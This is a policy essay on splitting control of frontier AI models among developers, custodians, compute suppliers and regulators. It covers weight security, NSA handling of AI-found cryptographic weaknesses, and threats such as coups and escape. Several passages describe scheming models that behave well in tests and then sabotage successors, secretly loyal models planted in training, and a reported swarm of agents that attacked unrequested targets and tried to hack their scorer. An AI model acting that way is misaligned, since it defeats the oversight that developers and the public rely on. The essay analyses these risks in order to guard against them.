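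The order may also be a useful start. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that any mandatory system would need a government benchmark for dangerous abilities as its foundation, whatever the order says about licensing. A later Congress could take over the benchmark and add deadlines, published thresholds and appeals.

Elections are a slow remedy, however, and voters can't punish a decision they never hear about. The better reply to the objection is that a government veto doesn't have to belong to one person. In June a single department judged the evidence, imposed the restriction, negotiated the terms and decided when to lift it. A law could instead have CAISI test models, Commerce impose emergency restrictions and a court decide whether to extend them. The president could still pressure CAISI and Commerce, as presidents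 have pressured nuclear and offshore regulators, but would need a judge's approval to keep a model off the market for long.

A divided veto protects developers from a government that refuses too many releases, but does much less to stop one that approves a model too readily because it wants the model for itself. The Pentagon's complaint about Claude was that Claude refused too much, and a court that can only end restrictions cannot impose one. Members of the public, or at least an independent inspector, would need the right to challenge approvals as well as refusals, and none of the three bills appears to offer it.

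## Who should hold model weights and the attack knowledge models produce

In June 2026 the US government took two models off the market without holding a copy of either. Warner's bill would require developers to give the weights of new models to the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. By December the NSA was also considering a rule that would give it the first look at weaknesses that developers' models find in encryption.

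Model weights are enormous files that do nothing until someone loads them onto chips, while a description of a weakness in encryption may fit on a few pages. An attacker gains most from the weakness while nobody else knows about it, but everyone else needs to learn of it in time to replace what it breaks. The same organization may therefore not be a good holder of both assets.

### Weights cannot stay in a vault

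A popular model runs as many copies at once, each spread over several chips, because one copy can serve only a limited number of people. Researchers need more copies to retrain and test. RAND (2024), an American research organisation that interviewed more than thirty specialists about protecting weights, lists five settings in which a model needs protection: training, research, internal use, service to the public, and use on another organisation's premises. A thief needs to steal only the least protected copy. To run it, the thief also needs computers and the model's design, which they might work out from the weights.

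RAND defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Every level includes the requirements of the ones below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of its requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access controls, logs and the ordinary protections of a commercial data centre |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, guarded buildings, outside security reviews |
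| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Few people with access, software that makes copying the weights harder, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, protection for weights in use, vetting of investors, four layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

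In 2024 RAND thought that security level 5 (SL5) could not yet be reached and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, to which security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, aims to make it possible by 2028 or 2029, though some of the necessary chips do not exist yet. The draft assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

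RAND's specialists disagreed most about the measures that would slow researchers down. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Some considered limits on outgoing data extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others considered them ineffective and harmful.

A rough calculation suggests that both sides could be right, about different models. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes, or 2 × 10¹² bytes, and the hardware lets 125,000 bytes a second leave the building:

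2 × 10¹² ÷ 125,000 = 16 million seconds, or about 185 days

The guards would have half a year to notice a theft. But sending a million customers ten words a second each, at about six bytes a word, takes 60 million bytes a second. A limit high enough to allow that would let the same amount of data out in a little over nine hours.

Strict custody therefore suits an unreleased model much better than a deployed one. Even RAND's level 5 exempts weights in production use from the isolated network. The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends starting with internal models for a different reason: they include the most dangerous ones. Developers keep versions without safeguards for testing and train some models to deceive or misbehave so that researchers can study them.

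### What the breaches of 2026 reached

According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, frontier developers are at roughly level 3, so a determined state could probably break in. The essay lists several lapses at Anthropic. In March 2026 the company misconfigured its publishing system and revealed the existence of its Mythos Preview model too early. It also accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. In April an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic opened it to a few partners.

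That group could use the model, which is serious because the model is so good at hacking. Theft of the weights would be worse, because a developer cannot recall them the way it can cut off an unauthorised user.

*AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes how a security startup called Cathedral used AI agents in October to enter Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in less than 12 hours. The agents reached meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and messages on Slack, the company's internal chat, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). Anthropic said its monitoring had caught some of this before Cathedral reported it. It also said the agents did not reach source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

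The same month, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights. Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty.

No weights are known to have left either company in these incidents. This is only weak evidence that the weights are safe, because outsiders might not hear of a theft by a competent intelligence service. But it does suggest that the companies guard their weights better than their office systems.

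However, chat messages and executives' conversations contain a developer's training secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that know-how, unlike weights, is scattered across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and that a short conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of it. A rival with the know-how would still have to pay for the chips and the training run, but could skip years of research.

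An outside custodian would have made little difference to these breaches. It would have held the weights, which the intruders apparently never reached, while the researchers went on discussing their methods in the same chat rooms. The breaches are a good reason to improve security at developers, but they give little reason to take custody away from them.

### Developer, cloud company or state agency

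A developer knows where its copies of the weights are and which researchers need one. It also has a strong reason to stop rivals from stealing them, but less reason to pay for protection against harms that would mostly fall on other people, such as a foreign military using the model against a power grid. RAND's security level 4 requires an organisation to put preventing leaks ahead of its other goals, and level 5 puts security well ahead of keeping the service running. A company that has only a few months to recover the cost of a model will find both requirements painful.

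The big cloud companies already have working copies of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on their machines. They run data centres very well, and RAND points out that a developer gets many basic protections by renting from them. But Amazon serves both developers, so one break-in there could expose both sets of weights. Cloud companies also make rival models and invest in the developers, which would give them conflicts of interest in guarding the weights, and RAND's security level 4 requires a developer to vet its investors.

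Foreign spies can also breach these companies. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read senior American officials' email. The government's Cyber Safety Review Board, in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), blamed a series of avoidable errors and a poor security culture at Microsoft.

The NSA understands state attackers better than any company does because it carries out such attacks itself. It can also investigate its staff far more thoroughly than a company can. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sorts employees into five levels of sensitivity and requires interviews with their references at the upper levels. It leaves open whether private vetting can be good enough without government involvement. But vetting did not stop Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor with a security clearance, from copying a huge number of secret documents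 in 2013. A state facility that held every developer's weights would also be a more attractive target than any single developer's storage.

A government entrusted with model weights would also want to use them. If the Pentagon had held its own copy of Claude's weights, it might not have needed Anthropic's agreement to any of the uses they fought over in 2026. The same concern applies to Warner's bill, unless Congress limits what the NSA may do with the weights and requires the agency to delete them after testing.

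On this evidence, the best arrangement leaves the weights with the developer but takes away some of its discretion. A law could set a minimum security level for each class of model, let inspectors try to break in, and require approval from someone outside the company before anyone copies an unreleased model to a new site. The government could vet key staff and warn developers about attackers without keeping a copy of the weights. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach the highest security level, and the government could fund much of that work without taking custody of the weights.

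### The cryptography dispute of December 2026

Encryption depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. If someone finds a way to solve one quickly, everyone who uses encryption based on it has to replace it, which takes years, whereas a software maker can often fix a programming mistake in days. The world was already moving to **post-quantum cryptography**, new methods meant to resist quantum computers, when AI models began to find weaknesses in the old methods and in some of the proposed new ones.

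At first a developer could publish what it found. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that researchers using Mythos Preview had seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method of signing digital documents. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. No working system depended on HAWK, so publication did no harm and may have kept a weak method from becoming a standard. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at finding such weaknesses, because so many new standards were still under consideration.

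The later findings concerned encryption already in use. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They did not name the affected methods, but said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's post-quantum standards. The companies had reported the weaknesses promptly to the government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when.

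The government's own announcements on 2 December were harder to interpret. Three agencies, including the NSA, jointly reported no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice the same day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both statements could be true if an attack requires more computing power than is practical today but will become practical later. VandeHei (2026) gives some support to this reading in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reporting that the companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

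The NSA had meanwhile asked the developers to stop looking. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News, cites sources who said that Anthropic had held back such work since October, that Google's had almost stopped in November, and that OpenAI had paused too. VandeHei thought it unclear whether every company had complied. Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a pause in their statement, but said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods.

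The Reuters sources also described rules the NSA was considering. Industry researchers would need a US security clearance for sensitive cryptographic work, commercial users would get less help finding weaknesses, and the NSA would see any significant finding first. It was not clear whether the rules would be compulsory or which agency would enforce them.

Sam Altman of OpenAI said the government was right to decide "who sees what when". The cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian thought the effort was bound to fail because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and foreign companies would do the same research.

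*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) makes a more careful version of this objection. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts that researchers should disclose dangerous findings responsibly and sometimes give others time to prepare. But she distinguishes delaying publication from delaying the research. People trust an encryption method because experts have spent years trying to break it and failed, so a country that stops trying loses its grounds for trust. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument is standard among cryptographers.

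The dates support Goldwasser's position. One Reuters source said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know more about the danger than almost anyone, expect to need until the first half of 2027 to move their own systems to the new standards, and hospitals and small banks will take longer. If others are close to making the same discoveries, a pause of a few months cannot protect all these systems until they have moved.

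The NSA's best reply is that findings can't be stolen if nobody makes them. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work. This argument is strong while developers' security remains near level 3, but it would weaken as that security improved. It is a better reason to move the research to better-protected computers than to stop it.

### An agency with two missions

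VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to handle a sudden encryption crisis. He also reports that it examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Giving the NSA the first look is a problem because it also collects foreign intelligence, partly by exploiting the flaws it would be asked to help fix.

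The government has had a procedure for this conflict for well over a decade. Under the **Vulnerabilities Equities Process**, officials decide whether to tell a technology's maker about a flaw or keep it secret for spying, policing or military use. The White House published the current rules in 2017, in *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*. The process works roughly as follows:

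1. An agency that discovers a flaw not yet publicly known submits it, with a recommendation to disclose or withhold it.
2. Other agencies normally have five working days to agree or object.
3. If they disagree, a board representing ten departments and agencies weighs how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, and what it is worth to intelligence. The board votes if it cannot reach consensus.
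4. An agency that loses can appeal through the National Security Council.
5. If the government keeps a flaw secret, the board reconsiders it every year.

The rules favour disclosure in most cases but allow exceptions, including for flaws covered by confidentiality agreements with partners. The NSA runs the secretariat. In 2023 the government disclosed 39 flaws through the process, ten of which it had considered in earlier years, according to a report from the Director of National Intelligence. The report did not give the number the government withheld.

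An agency that keeps a software flaw secret can end up arming attackers against the public it is supposed to defend. The NSA reportedly exploited a weakness in Microsoft Windows for more than five years. Thieves then obtained the agency's tool and published it in April 2017, a month after Microsoft had issued a fix. Many people had not installed it, and in May criminals used the tool in the WannaCry attack, which infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries by RAND's count.

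*Liberty and Security in a Changing World* (2013), a report by President Obama's five-member Review Group written after Snowden's disclosures, had already recommended moving the NSA's defensive work to a separate agency within the Defense Department. Companies and foreign customers would hardly trust security advice from people whose colleagues wanted to get into their systems. That year, the press reported that the NSA had deliberately weakened an encryption standard, which gave them a concrete reason for distrust.

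The NSA did the opposite in 2016, when it merged its spying and defensive directorates, arguing that both studied the same networks and needed the same scarce experts. In 2019 it restored a separate defensive unit, the Cybersecurity Directorate, but kept it under the same director as the spying operations. This functional separation has the same weakness as the Atomic Energy Commission's, because one person can still overrule the defenders.

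The director of the NSA has also led Cyber Command, which conducts the armed forces' operations in computer networks, since it began work in 2010. Supporters say that a single leader can quickly decide whether to keep watching an enemy network or disrupt it, and that the command relies on the NSA's people and equipment. A 2022 review led by the retired general Joseph Dunford found substantial benefits in the arrangement. Critics say that the two jobs are too much for one person, and that a neutral official should settle conflicts between spying and fighting. The Review Group wanted separate leaders, but Obama kept a single leader. In 2016 Congress barred any split until the Pentagon's leaders had certified that it would not harm the command.

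Even an honest officer in this position would be a poor sole judge of what to do with a new weakness in encryption. The findings of 2026 also fit badly into the existing process, which officials designed mainly for flaws that one manufacturer can patch. The process usually starts with a weakness that only the government knows about. In December two companies also knew about the weaknesses, so the government could not quietly keep them for its own use unless the companies stayed silent. Clearances and classification could restore that option. One Reuters source said that some foreign cryptographers might even lose access to their own work.

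Congress could use the NSA's expertise without letting the agency control disclosure. The developer would report a serious finding both to the NSA and to a civilian agency with no spying mission, and keep its own copy. A board like the present one, with a civilian secretariat, would then set a date for telling the people who have to replace the affected encryption. The board could postpone the date for a stated reason, but not indefinitely. The civilian agency would need its own cryptographers, or it would end up accepting whatever the NSA told it.

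### Making less of the dangerous asset

A developer can also try to avoid producing the asset. Moonshot, a Chinese company, removed cyberattack material from the training data for its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, doubling the share of tasks it failed, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). But its predecessor had scored 33%, so the new model kept more than four-fifths of the improvement. Much of the skill probably comes from a general understanding of software, which no developer would want to remove.

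The modest reduction still matters because Moonshot published the weights in November and can't add safeguards to other people's copies. Someone with enough skill and computing power could train the missing material back in, but some attackers would not pay the extra expense.

Removing knowledge of cryptography would be harder still, since a model that is good at mathematics can work much of it out. Anthropic and OpenAI also found the weaknesses by testing what unreleased models could do. A developer that never ran such tests would have no dangerous findings to guard, but it would release its models without knowing whether customers could use them to find the same weaknesses.

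Developers have more choice about whether to keep the special versions of models they build. A developer may need a model without safeguards for a few weeks of testing, or use a model trained to deceive in one set of experiments. Once the work is finished, the developer can delete the weights and keep the training recipe secure, so that a thief who later breaks into its servers finds fewer of its most dangerous models.

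## What a split would prevent, threat by threat

Leaving the weights with the developer makes sense if theft is the only worry. But people who want to divide control of frontier AI also fear hasty launches, secret research, coups, abusive governments and models that escape control. A custodian that does little to stop thieves might still help with some of these. We can explore this by imagining a complete split and following a single model through it.

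### One model in four institutions

In this example, four institutions with different owners divide control of a model called Heron. A laboratory designs and trains it. A custodian stores the weights and holds the only key that decrypts them, so nobody can start a new copy without the custodian's agreement. A supplier owns the computers, and a licensing body decides whether the public may use the model. Nobody may work for more than one of the four.

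| Stage | What happens | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The laboratory trains Heron on the supplier's computers | The laboratory; the supplier |
| Storage | The custodian encrypts the finished weights | The custodian, by refusing to unlock them again |
| Internal use | The laboratory's staff and AI agents use Heron to build the next model | The laboratory; the custodian, by withholding the key; the supplier, by cutting off the computers |
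| Release | Customers start using Heron | All four |
| Repair | Someone finds a dangerous flaw | All four can suspend the service, but only the laboratory can retrain the model |

The licensing body is the only outside institution whose job is to judge whether Heron is dangerous, and it has no authority until the laboratory wants to release something. The custodian and the supplier could stop internal use, but their jobs are to prevent theft and keep the machines running. Unless a law specified when they must refuse, they would have little more reason to do so than Anthropic's cloud suppliers have now.

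### Hasty release

The licensing body is most useful against a hasty release, because it earns nothing from a launch. The best precedent is the Atomic Energy Commission, which both regulated and promoted reactors, and whose leaders played down bad cooling tests. The custodian and the supplier would add almost no protection, because they would be judging Heron with less information than the licensing body has.

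The laboratory's easiest way round a licence is to avoid calling anything a release. It could give Heron to a few hundred "research partners", or get a licence for a weak model and then strengthen it with monthly updates. A licence would therefore have to limit the number of users and cover all changes since the last review.

Licensing is also less disruptive than a split, because it works just as well if the laboratory keeps the weights and owns its computers. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The same month, OpenAI asked Congress to require independent assessment and evaluation before deployment (Stanciuc, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it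 adjourns*, 2026).

Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they followed every AI rule (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). Liability gives a laboratory a reason to look for dangers the official tests miss, but that incentive is much weaker for a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for.

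### Internal use, which a release veto does not reach

The version of a model that a laboratory uses internally can be more dangerous than the one it sells. Employees often use versions that comply with any request, as Kwon and Casper explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). An internal model may also read the company's private code, change experimental code and start training runs. Customers, journalists and competitors notice when a public model misbehaves, but outsiders learn of an internal model's misbehavior only if the company tells them.

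Between August and October 2026, a small team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

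Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a 1.9-fold speed-up on the main benchmark index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

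Nobody could have made this estimate from outside. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that anyone looking only at public models can still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Anthropic was also more reassuring in public than in private. Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that in August the company told the public AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while calling a higher figure plausible in the private version of the same report.

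METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help competitors.

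Existing laws only partly cover internal use. California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own frontier models, as *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes. Developers send the state quarterly summaries without the underlying test results, and no independent body verifies the summaries. New York's RAISE Act is similar. Kwon and Casper point out that some duties under both laws apply only when a company uses a model "extensively", a term neither law defines.

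The EU's AI Act appears to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but it exempts those developed and used solely for scientific research. A federal bill introduced in 2025 would let officials demand a developer's code, data and weights, but they could enforce it only against systems released outside the company.

#### Fourteen days or ninety

A **waiting period** would restrict internal use directly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. The speed limit would make a laboratory wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one.

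Anthropic will try a shorter version voluntarily. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. Häggström (2026) considers this absurdly short in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes that once AI can fully improve itself, it might need six more generations of Claude to reach extreme capabilities, so the waits would add only 84 days. The experiment may still be useful practice, because Anthropic will have to work out which uses count as capabilities research.

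Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, supports the waiting period but would make the laboratory release the model first. No model could help build its successor until the public had used it for at least 90 days. Without this rule, Patel expects companies to release less and less, because safeguards, interfaces and legal checks take effort away from research, and because reaching superintelligence first would be worth far more than selling today's models. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) also warned in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that companies might cut back public releases for competitive advantage.

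Faster progress makes the gap between internal and public models more important. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, a laboratory whose internal model is 90 days ahead of its public one has a lead that used to take 171 days to build. Patel's rule would let the public, competitors and governments see roughly what the laboratory has before the laboratory uses it to move further ahead.

Patel also argues that if a model can't be trusted with the public, it can't be trusted to build its successor. This is persuasive if the model might deceive people or escape, but less so if the danger is misuse by strangers, because a company can watch a few thousand employees much more closely than hundreds of millions of customers. Patel answers that monitoring too weak to catch a customer designing a bioweapon would also miss AI agents sabotaging the next model. This is somewhat persuasive, because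 a lab may run many more AI agents than it has employees.

In Heron's divided system, Patel's rule would greatly extend the licensing body's power, because refusing to release Heron would also stop the laboratory from using it to build the next model. But a government could then halt a company's research by delaying a decision on its application, so the licensing body would need a deadline and the company would need a right to appeal.

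The rule also has a gap. Patel would let Anthropic use Mythos internally once the related Fable had been publicly available. A laboratory could therefore satisfy the rule by releasing a heavily restricted version, yet learn little about how the unrestricted one behaves.

#### What a custodian or supplier could add

A custodian could enforce a waiting period by using its key to limit how many copies of Heron the laboratory can run. Copies are easier for an outsider to count than safety tests are to tell apart from capabilities research. The custodian could unlock Heron on, say, 1% of the laboratory's chips during the wait, which might be enough for most tests but not for running Heron as a huge workforce of AI researchers. The laboratory could still learn something useful from a small number of copies, and it could use an earlier version saved during training unless the rule also covered earlier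 versions.

The supplier could help to detect undeclared use by comparing totals. Suppose the laboratory rents 400,000 chips. It declares training runs that occupy 150,000 of them, and its customers' requests need about 170,000:

400,000 − 150,000 − 170,000 = 80,000 chips

The remaining 20% must be idle or doing internal work. If the figure was 5% a year earlier, an inspector would know to ask why it had risen. But the inspector would need every supplier's records to calculate this share, and it would not show what the research was about.

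Finding that out requires people inside the laboratory. Kwon and Casper note that American nuclear plants have resident inspectors with immediate access to monitoring data. The government put them there without taking over the plants. Anthropic already works with embedded evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. A law could extend this to every frontier developer and give the regulator a right to the unredacted findings.

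Stix and colleagues would add tests for deceptive behaviour before internal use, limits on which employees can use the most capable models, and an internal board to oversee both. These measures would be cheaper than moving the weights. A custodian's main advantage is that it could make the laboratory wait even if its leaders changed their minds.

### Theft of the weights

A custodian would do little to prevent the theft of Heron's working copies on the supplier's computers or of the laboratory's training secrets.

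The nuclear precedent is mixed for a similar reason. The United States protected its bombs much better than its nuclear secrets. Requiring developers to meet set security levels and undergo test break-ins would give most of the benefit without transferring the assets to a new owner.

### A small group that uses AI to seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove an old protection against coups. Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and enough of them may refuse. A leader with loyal AI systems and robots would need far fewer people. Davidson and colleagues are considering AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, hacking and political strategy, and they identify three conditions that would make a coup more likely:

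- **Singular loyalty:** AI systems openly obey one leader. An army might, for example, buy robots that put the president's orders above the law.
- **Secret loyalty:** AI systems appear to serve everyone but work for a hidden master.
- **Exclusive access:** a few people can use capabilities that nobody else has.

One condition can lead to another. A chief executive could replace researchers with obedient AI systems and order them to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors, and eventually to systems an army buys.

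A split would remove much of the exclusive access inside a laboratory. A chief executive who wanted a million copies of Heron for private use would need the custodian to unlock them and the supplier to run them. Davidson and colleagues recommend a step in this direction, "vertical disintegration". They would encourage separate organisations to adapt models and sell access, and discourage AI companies from designing their own chips. Inside a laboratory, they would have different teams control different stages of development.

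The split would leave the other two conditions largely in place. Whether military robots obey one person depends on what the army buys and how it sets up the chain of command. A secret loyalty enters during training, before the custodian receives the weights, so the custodian would be guarding a compromised model. It could record a digital fingerprint of the weights to detect later tampering, but the fingerprint would not reveal a loyalty that was already there.

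*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested how easily auditors could find a secret loyalty. The researchers built one into models of three sizes, then tried to detect it by questioning the models with five levels of help. Their success rate rose when they knew whom the model served, but it was low throughout. Monitoring the training data reliably identified the examples that had planted the loyalty. A real conspirator might hide the loyalty in other ways, but the test suggests that an auditor needs the laboratory's data much more than possession of the weights.

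The easiest way round the split is therefore to corrupt the model during training. The cheaper remedy is to give independent auditors the training data and code, and have several people review code changes.

A split could even make a coup easier if it put every laboratory's models under one custodian, whose head would be worth bribing or replacing. Davidson and colleagues make a similar objection to a single national AI project. They argue that nobody outside it would understand its models well enough to audit them, and that every government system built on them might have the same hidden loyalty. They accept that one project could be more secure and reduce racing between companies, but they would avoid it unless other risks made it necessary.

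### Abuse by the state

A separate custodian, supplier and laboratory protect the public from the state only if they can refuse its orders. Anthropic could resist the Pentagon's terms in 2026 because it was a private company and could sue. The civilian custodians of nuclear weapons had no such independence from the president.

*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) compares dividing computing power to counterbalancing, in which a ruler splits the armed forces so that no commander can easily seize power. The split helps only if no single coalition can disable every way of recovering control. Checking this is a hitting-set problem, which involves listing who is needed for each way of recovering control and then finding the smallest group that includes at least one person or institution from every list.

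Suppose a government is using Heron to spy on its opponents. If either the custodian or the supplier can stop the model alone, the government has to control both to keep it running. It would need to control only one if the law required the two to act together to stop Heron. The rule should therefore let either institution stop the model alone but require both to agree before anyone restarts it.

Even this division fails if one president owns the supplier and can dismiss the custodian's head. Adding more institutions would not help unless different people appointed their leaders. A government could also get round the division by declaring an emergency, which is how American commanders could end civilian custody of nuclear weapons.

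Published rules and quick access to a court would cost less than creating new institutions. Davidson and colleagues also recommend that governments buy AI for military systems from several independent providers and share information about frontier models with legislators from all the major parties.

### A model with aims of its own

An AI system is **scheming** if it secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. For example, Heron might behave well in tests and then weaken its successor's safeguards when the laboratory used it for research. Stix and colleagues worry most about this kind of internal use because a scheming model could gain access to more and more of the company's resources without anyone noticing.

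A less subtle failure happened in a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026), a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program scoring their performance. They were being scored, which suggests they were in training or testing, where a release licence would not have applied.

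The most useful boundary is between the laboratory and the supplier, provided the supplier can cut the power without using any system that Heron can reach. A custodian could also keep the weights on a network with no outside connection. No precedent is closely comparable, because bombs, power stations and railways do not try to get round the people controlling them. The model could most easily get round the boundary by acting during ordinary research, while everyone still thinks it is working properly.

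Isolation, close monitoring and a shutdown procedure that staff regularly test would cost much less than separate ownership. In July 2026, House members from both parties introduced a bill that would require AI companies to have a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) links the bill to the OpenAI hack. The switch would work only if someone noticed the danger in time, and it would give the government another way to punish a company it disliked.

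### The six dangers compared

| Danger | Boundary that helps most | Closest precedent | Easiest way round | Cheaper remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty release | Laboratory and licensing body | The Atomic Energy Commission's cooling tests | Call the launch a trial, or strengthen an approved model with updates | A release licence, with nothing else divided |
| Undisclosed internal use | Laboratory and custodian, if the custodian rations the key | Resident inspectors at nuclear plants | Call capabilities research a test, or use an earlier copy | Embedded evaluators who report to a regulator |
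| Theft of weights | Laboratory and custodian | Nuclear weapons stayed secure, but secrets leaked | Attack a working copy, or steal the training secrets | Required security levels and test break-ins |
| Coup by a small group | Laboratory and both the custodian and the supplier | Early civilian custody of nuclear weapons | Build in a secret loyalty during training | Audits of training data and code |
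| Abuse by the state | Government and private institutions that can refuse it | Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon | Replace the institutions' leaders, or declare an emergency | Published rules, courts and several providers |
| A model with its own aims | Laboratory and a supplier with an independent off switch | None | Act during ordinary research | Isolation, monitoring and tested shutdowns |

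### What a full split would cost

Each extra approval adds delay and another chance of wrongly refusing a sound request. Suppose the custodian, the supplier and the licensing body each mistakenly refuse one sound request in ten, independently of one another. All three would approve a sound request only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, of the time, so the system would wrongly hold up more than a quarter of sound requests. If each review took 30 days and they ran one after another, the laboratory would lose 90 days of the short period in which it recovers a model's cost. If all three bodies reviewed a request at the same time, the delay would fall to 30 days, but the number of mistakes would stay the same.

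Some of the lost time would come from safety research. People who study how a model works, or train it to behave better, need the weights every day, and they learn most from the newest models. A rule against internal use could exempt safety work, but people could then pass off other research as safety work.

Each of the four institutions can also assume that another has dealt with a danger, as Railtrack and its contractors did at Hatfield. All four could suspend Heron, but the law would need to make one of them responsible for suspending it immediately.

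Foreign developers would not have to split. By some estimates, Chinese models are only about 90 days behind American ones, which is as long as Patel's waiting period. American laboratories would keep some of their lead during a wait, because they could continue research with older models, but repeated waits would reduce it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore probably require an agreement with China.

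Amodei is more optimistic. According to Mowshowitz, he thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down, such as export controls on chips.

How much a split would help foreign rivals depends heavily on which function the law takes away. A release licence may cost a company a lot of money, but it barely slows research because the laboratory can keep using the model itself. A waiting period or a rationed key slows research, and so helps foreign rivals more, but it also limits internal use, which a release licence does not.

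## AI agents that work on both sides of a boundary

The estimate of how many sound requests a full split would delay assumed that Heron's custodian, supplier and licensing body made their mistakes independently. Independence matters even more when the mistake is to let a danger through, because three institutions protect the public better than one only if each has a fair chance of noticing what the others miss. All three would probably hand much of their work to AI agents, and those agents could be copies of one model.

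The argument against relying on separate institutions in these conditions has four steps:

1. Separate institutions check each other only if their judgements and interests differ.
2. Each institution will delegate work to AI agents.
3. Those agents may share a model, a maker or access rights.
4. The checks may therefore fail together, even if the institutions have different owners.

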